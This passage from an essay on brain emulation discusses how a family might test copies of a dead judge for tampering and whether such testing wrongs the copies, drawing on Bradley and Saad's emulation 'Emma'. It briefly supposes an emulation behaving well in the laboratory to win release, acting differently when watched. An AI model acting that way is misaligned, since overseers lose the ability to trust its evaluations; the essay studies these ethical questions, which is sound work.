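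The references are most useful once there is a particular reaction to investigate. An old friend may remember the honeymoon, or an independent copy from the same scan may react the same way. If neither does and the reaction benefits the builder, the family has good reason to suspect tampering. They still wouldn't have proof, because honest choices in fitting could make the copies differ, and the judge might have been grateful to an AI system and never mentioned it.

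### Whether testing wrongs the copies

A copy faithful enough to be worth testing may also be someone who can be wronged. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company makes from scans of thousands of people. The company tests Emma, changes whatever it dislikes and repeats the process until she is safe and useful. They list ten ways this plausibly wrongs her. Four could apply directly to testing the judge's copies: deceiving them, making them suffer, watching them constantly and destroying them.

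They think the need to test creates a reason to deceive. Emma might behave well in the laboratory to win her release, so the company convinces her that she is already free and watches what she does. Even after her release, the company has a reason to leave her unsure whether she is still being tested. The judge's family would have the same reasons to keep a copy from learning that its panel was a mock one.

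The company might defend deleting copies of Emma as protection against a dangerous system. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the deleted copies threatened nobody, and that the company created the danger itself. They also argue that a pleasant life for one copy can't make up for harm to another, just as a thief can't repay a victim by giving a stranger a present. They don't claim ethical testing is impossible, but they would delay building such systems until someone answers these objections.

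The judge's case is better in that she could agree to the tests before the scan. Hanson similarly expects that copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. Bradley and Saad distrust consent that a company obtains by manipulating an emulation, but the judge would have consented before there was an emulation to manipulate. It's less clear that her consent would bind a copy that woke up in a mock hearing and wanted to go on living. Her consent also seems a much better justification for an hour of harmless deception than for 30,000 deletions.

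The family could avoid most deletions by resetting a single copy to its saved state after each trial, though people dispute whether this ends a life or only erases ten minutes of memory. They could also store the tested copies and decide later whether to delete them.

The family can compare images, lists of synapses and fitted values without running a copy, so they should do as much of that as possible first. When they have to stage something, they could begin with a mock vote, which the judge would probably have forgiven. Emma's company also tests her with bereavement. The family might learn something from telling a copy that one of its children had died, but they should need a much stronger reason to do it.
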